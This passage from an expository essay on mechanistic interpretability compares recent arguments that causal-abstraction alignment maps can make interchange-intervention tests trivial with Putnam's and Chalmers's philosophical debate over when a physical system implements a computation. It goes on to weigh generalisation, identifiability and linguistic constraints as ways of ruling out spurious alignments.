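They use the copying network as a counterexample. Removing the null-space part of the third neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the signal fails the test. They say that rescaling the vector to length one would increase the loss, but it restores the full 5. The supposedly illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because only one combination of the three neurons affects the output. Either way, the test does not distinguish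 the two directions in this network, which supports their broader point.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task with 91.6% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components usually share a signal and three such effects together would change the answer.

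Sutter and colleagues accept that using a null space is not unfaithful in itself. They object to parasite features because the network does not use the discriminative and steering directions together, even though the discriminative direction may matter elsewhere, as gender does for pronouns, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. This objection avoids the dispute over null spaces but depends on a notion of causal independence that they leave informal. They suggest two sufficient signs of independence: the features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction does not affect the boundary that the other sets. Independence is fairly obvious for gender and verb number but not for the carry, so the landscape and the ablation matter much more for the carry.

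### Algorithms that linear maps still exclude

The linear theorem is much weaker than the unrestricted one, which needs no particular directions and covers every algorithm that solves the task and fits into the network. A linear parasite feature requires one direction that already separates the inputs by the right variable and another that already steers the output the right way. The linear theorem also covers only algorithms with a single two-valued variable, although the paper that proves it says it should extend to more complex ones.

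Steerability alone excludes many algorithms. For example, in the XOR network it excludes the algorithm that copies the first bit, because whether changing that bit should raise or lower the output depends on the second bit.

The number of false alignments that remain possible depends on how many suitable directions a layer contains. If a layer separates inputs by 50 features and has steering directions for 50 kinds of output, there are 2,500 ways to pair them. A linear map could join any pair that meets the conditions, even if the network uses only a few dozen of these pairs.

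## The older argument about physical systems and the reply from generalisation

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions rules out most false alignments, but not all. Philosophers met a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object such as a brain to run a program. One answer was that some mapping must translate the object's states into the program's states. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if any mapping is allowed, a rock runs every program of a certain simple kind.

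### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes and analyses Putnam's proof. The proof concerns finite-state automata without inputs, which have a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

The proof assumes that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice. For a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, let s₁ be the set of all its physical states during the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No physical state belongs to two of these sets, so one can define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".

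| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of physical states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Defined state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock goes through the states that the automaton's table requires. To match a different automaton, one only has to group the seven sets differently. The grouping has the same role as an alignment map, and whoever chooses it already knows the sequence of the rock's states and the sequence of the automaton's states.

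Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim in less detail. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but that whether something computes would still depend on an observer's interpretation.

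Putnam also considered automata with inputs and outputs. He made a weaker claim about these, because a rock does not give the right outputs. He claimed that any system with the right outputs for each input implements every automaton with those outputs. He argued that functionalism, which ties having a mind to the right internal organisation, would then reduce to behaviourism, which looks only at behaviour. The 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues has the same form. If a network meets the theorem's other assumptions, solving a task is enough for it to implement any algorithm for that task.

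### Clocks, dials and memories

Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence of events. If the system were in a state that corresponds to A, it would have to move to one that corresponds to B, however it had got there. The rock fails this requirement because slightly different surroundings could have sent it through different states. The automaton's table may also include a step from C to D, even if those states never came up. Some physical state must then correspond to C and lead to one that corresponds to D, but Putnam's grouping doesn't provide any.

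He then showed that very simple systems can meet this requirement. Suppose a system contains a clock, which runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The pair [i, j] denotes clock state i and dial position j. With the dial at 1, the states [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on stand for the automaton's actual run. If C does not occur in that run, [1, 2] can stand for C, [2, 2] for D, and so on. Had the dial been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D as the table requires. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

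Inputs make the construction harder, because a state must lead to different next states for different inputs. An "input memory", a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, solves this. Chalmers showed that any system with an input memory, a dial and the right outputs implements every automaton with those outputs. In one of his examples, a machine that always outputs zero, if given an input memory and a dial, implements a machine that works out whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way.

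This result is very close to the 2025 theorem:

| | Input memory (1996) | Alignment map (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | right output for every input sequence | right output for every input |
| Information | a different state for every input sequence | a different hidden state for every input |
| Reading a state | recover the inputs, then run the automaton on them | recover the input, then apply the algorithm's rules |
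| Cases that never occur by themselves | other dial positions | unused hidden states |

In both constructions, the part of the system that records the input may do nothing else. The XOR network's second neuron stored the first bit and had no effect on the output, but the proof relied on it to tell inputs apart.

The alignment maps in the 2025 theorem pass a harder test, however. The states in Chalmers's construction are indivisible, so they have no parts to recombine. An interchange intervention combines part of one state with part of another, and the alignment map must send each combination to a hidden state that produces the right output. The theorem's maps do this for every intervention that the definition allows, so requiring the right behaviour in states that did not occur will not exclude them.

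Some philosophers deny that unrealised possibilities matter. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), rejects Chalmers's appeal to them. Tim Maudlin had earlier asked whether blocking an inactive connection could change what a system consciously experiences. This dispute is about minds. It matters less for interpretability, because researchers want to know what a network would do in other states and can put it into those states to find out.

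### Separate physical parts

For his second requirement, Chalmers replaced simple automata with combinatorial state automata, whose state is a list of components, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each component's next value depends on the current components and the inputs. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component and make the right transition from every combination of component values.

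Giving each component its own input memory fails this test. Suppose each component adds the input I to its record, so the state [a, b, c] becomes [aI, bI, cI]. The first component then becomes aI whatever the other two contain, but in the automaton its next value usually depends on them.

A false implementation must therefore copy everything into every component, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. The proof of the 2025 theorem uses the same method, with a hidden state's number written into every latent variable. In a physical system, the records triple in length at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. Chalmers concluded that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton this way.

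That safeguard doesn't carry over to neural networks. In exact arithmetic, one activation can hold a number with as many digits as necessary. A long chain of variables would exhaust any real network's precision, but researchers usually test algorithms with only a few variables, often all in one layer, so the required precision hardly grows.

The requirement of separate regions excludes the construction if neurons count as the regions. In the XOR network, one neuron would then have to hold the variable v of the algorithm that copies the first bit. The second neuron is the natural choice because it equals that bit, but swapping it leaves the base's answer unchanged. Swapping the first neuron instead gives the source's answer. Either way, the network matches the algorithm in only 8 of the 16 interventions.

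If the regions are neurons, the requirement is essentially constructive abstraction, the strictest definition in the first section. Like that definition, it rules out networks that merely store two variables as a sum and a difference, along with most published results from distributed alignment search. Chalmers suspected that the requirement was too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can move a value from place to place and track it with a pointer, so the value has no fixed region.

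He suggested a two-stage definition for such cases, in which the system implements a more complex automaton and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the simpler one. An alignment map could serve as this relation. How strict the definition is then depends on which relations it allows. Chalmers had already shown that if an arbitrary function of the whole system can define each component, the conditions for implementing an automaton with parts are no stricter than those for one without parts.

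He also suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, which would presumably rule out a lookup table, but he left open how to define uniformity. A trained RevNet that applies one general rule to all inputs might well count as uniform.

### Implementation without explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard call the 2025 theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. They treat implementation as essentially distributed abstraction, where the alignment map (which they call a "translation") must come from a permitted class, such as the linear functions or all invertible functions.

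They adopt the view that explaining something means knowing how to change it and what would happen if things were different. Even the strangest alignment map gives this control in principle, so they are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any class of maps, and they do not use the theorem as a reason to restrict the class. They accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

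One of their examples has the same structure as the toy network in the first section whose second neuron holds the product u₁u₂. In it, a circuit for the equality task has one part that computes whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer. Setting the first equality to "true" under the translation means changing both parts, so that the first always outputs "true" and the second compares only the last two objects instead of computing the whole answer. They say we may not want to explain such a system's success by the two-equalities algorithm, and they attribute this reluctance to our standards for good explanations.

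They also don't think linearity settles which maps are good. They cite many results that depend on linear maps and know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Linearly stored information may also be easier for later parts of a network to use. But they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give too reassuring an account of the experiments. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks of several layers. This was true of the copying algorithm, but reversible networks fitted other algorithms almost perfectly, so gradient descent can easily find a strange map.

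Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a good explanation to predict behaviour nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, they should also manage a version with arrows, provided they can tell "up" from "down". Failure would suggest that the child had learned something narrower. Researchers might also want to predict how a network will change with further training. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

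### Tables, rules and predictions

This reply works best against the map in the proof, because the map's table contains no information about new inputs. If a layer has n hidden states and there is one high-level variable, adding one input creates 2n new combinations of base and source. For the XOR network, a fifth input would add eight entries to the table, and the existing 12 would determine none of them. Someone would have to run the algorithm again to fill them in.

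Many learned maps, by contrast, work on interventions they were not trained on. In random language models, RevNets worked for new sentences, though not for new names in the largest model. The evidence against the reply is even stronger for trained networks. RevNets matched And-Or on new inputs in networks trained to use And-Or-And, and the linear map that Sutter and colleagues used to tie a review's sentiment to its topic worked for new words.

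Generalisation therefore distinguishes a rule from a lookup table, but the rule may be in the map rather than the network. A high score on new interventions lets us predict what the network and the map will do together, but Geiger, Harding and Icard want to predict what the network will do by itself.

Mistakes are more informative for that test than ordinary inputs, since all algorithms for a task give the same correct answers. Suppose a network wrongly treats the unequal objects D and E as equal. If it uses the two-equalities algorithm, it should get both (D, E, F, F) and (D, E, F, G) wrong, because the same false judgement enters both comparisons. The copying algorithm does everything in the last step, so if the network uses that algorithm, an error on one input gives no reason to expect an error on the other.

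A good alignment map could reveal such misjudgements in advance, since the latent variables for (D, E) would look like those for a matching pair. The kind of map used in the proof could not, because it identifies the input and applies the algorithm's rule to it, so its value for the first equality is correct even when the network is wrong. Researchers could run this test on the equality network, because it gets slightly under 1% of inputs wrong.

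Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case for another reason. An algorithm with the exception for D and E written into its rule would fit the network exactly, and the general algorithm would not. But the general algorithm may explain more, because it is simpler and lets us say that the network has misrepresented something. So perfect interventional agreement is not sufficient for a good explanation, and it is not always necessary either.

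### Agreement on a limited set of inputs

An explanation can be wrong even when its alignment map is simple, as a puzzle from recent discussion of causal abstraction shows. In the puzzle, a system has two input bits, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ into a hidden variable, copies the hidden variable to the output, and ignores x₂. An experimenter uses only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and proposes an algorithm that copies x₂ instead.

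On these inputs the hidden variable always equals x₂, and setting it to 0 or 1 has the same effect in the system and in the algorithm. The algorithm therefore passes every test, although it computes the output from the wrong input. On (1, 0), the algorithm gives 0 and the system gives 1.

Restricting the algorithm to inputs whose two bits are equal would make its predictions correct, but it would still incorrectly describe x₂ as causing the output. Testing more inputs with equal bits wouldn't expose this error. The experimenter has to test an input on which the bits differ.

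A more general version of the puzzle has no such remedy. For any system and any finite set of inputs, one can describe a second system that behaves the same way on all of those inputs and differently on another. This limits every empirical method, including ordinary accuracy tests. Researchers can only state which inputs a claim covers and choose test inputs that would reveal the most likely failures.

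### Constraints from linguistics and causal inference

Two position papers propose drawing constraints on alignment maps from outside sources. Salhan and Voudouris respond to the 2025 theorem in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They suggest restricting alignment maps to subspaces consistent with known linguistic rules, measuring how localised a representation is, and testing whether a feature is necessary as well as sufficient.

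One of their examples is a Turkish rule that turns n into the "ng" sound before g. The rule changes "sen" plus "ge" but not "sen" plus "de". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, we can use linguistics to predict the specific errors that interventions should cause. Removing the feature should leave a plain n in the first form, and stimulating it should produce "ng" in the second.

These predictions constrain the algorithm more than the map. An unrestricted map could produce the same errors in a model without such a feature, by sending each swapped state to a hidden state that yields the required form. A rule about sounds doesn't specify which directions in a layer may represent it. Linguistic theory would rule out the claim that a subject's gender controls the verb's number, but other spurious features match sensible hypotheses, as the carried 1 in Llama did.

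In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want constraints on the map itself. They draw on causal representation learning, which studies when data determine the underlying variables. Its central notion is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence agrees on it, perhaps up to harmless differences such as order and scale.

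They illustrate the problem with autoencoders. An encoder r turns activations x into latent variables, and a decoder q turns these back into activations. For any invertible function a,

$$(q \circ a)\big(a^{-1}(r(x))\big) = q(r(x))$$

so the encoder a⁻¹ ∘ r, together with the decoder q ∘ a, reconstructs the activations equally well with different latent variables. Reconstruction error can't show which set is meaningful. Interchange intervention accuracy has a similar weakness when very different maps all score 100%.

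More varied data can reduce the ambiguity. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under certain assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them. As in the puzzle of the two equal bits, the remedy is data in which one changes without the other.

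How much has to be identifiable depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying individual variables, while steering a model may only require identifying the right group of them. Identifying groups is enough for interchange interventions, because mixing latent variables within a group doesn't affect the result. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) connects the identifiability of such groups, or blocks, with constructive abstraction.

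This approach could remove a major source of spurious alignments. Distributed alignment search trains the map on the algorithm's answers, so a map can score well by supplying computation that the network lacks. If researchers instead learned the map from varied data and fixed it before any intervention, they could not adjust it to suit the algorithm, and a high score would be much stronger evidence. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about how concepts vary and how activations encode them, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has true concept labels for a language model. Recovering a concept also doesn't prove that the network uses it, so researchers would still need the interventions.

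Sutter and colleagues (2025) describe a dilemma. Linear maps may miss what a network stores non-linearly, unrestricted maps make the test trivial, and no principle determines how much complexity to accept for a higher score. They do not recommend a particular family of maps. They compare the problem to the debate about probes, in which researchers tried to control for memorisation, reported accuracy alongside complexity, measured how compactly a probe could encode its labels, or trained probes without labels. None of these proposals settled the debate.

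Without a general rule, researchers have to justify their choice of map separately for each network and variable. A non-linear map is well justified for the recurrent networks with "onion" storage, because there is independent evidence of how they store position. It is less justified for the order of two names in the trained 410M Pythia model, where an orthogonal map does almost as well as a RevNet.
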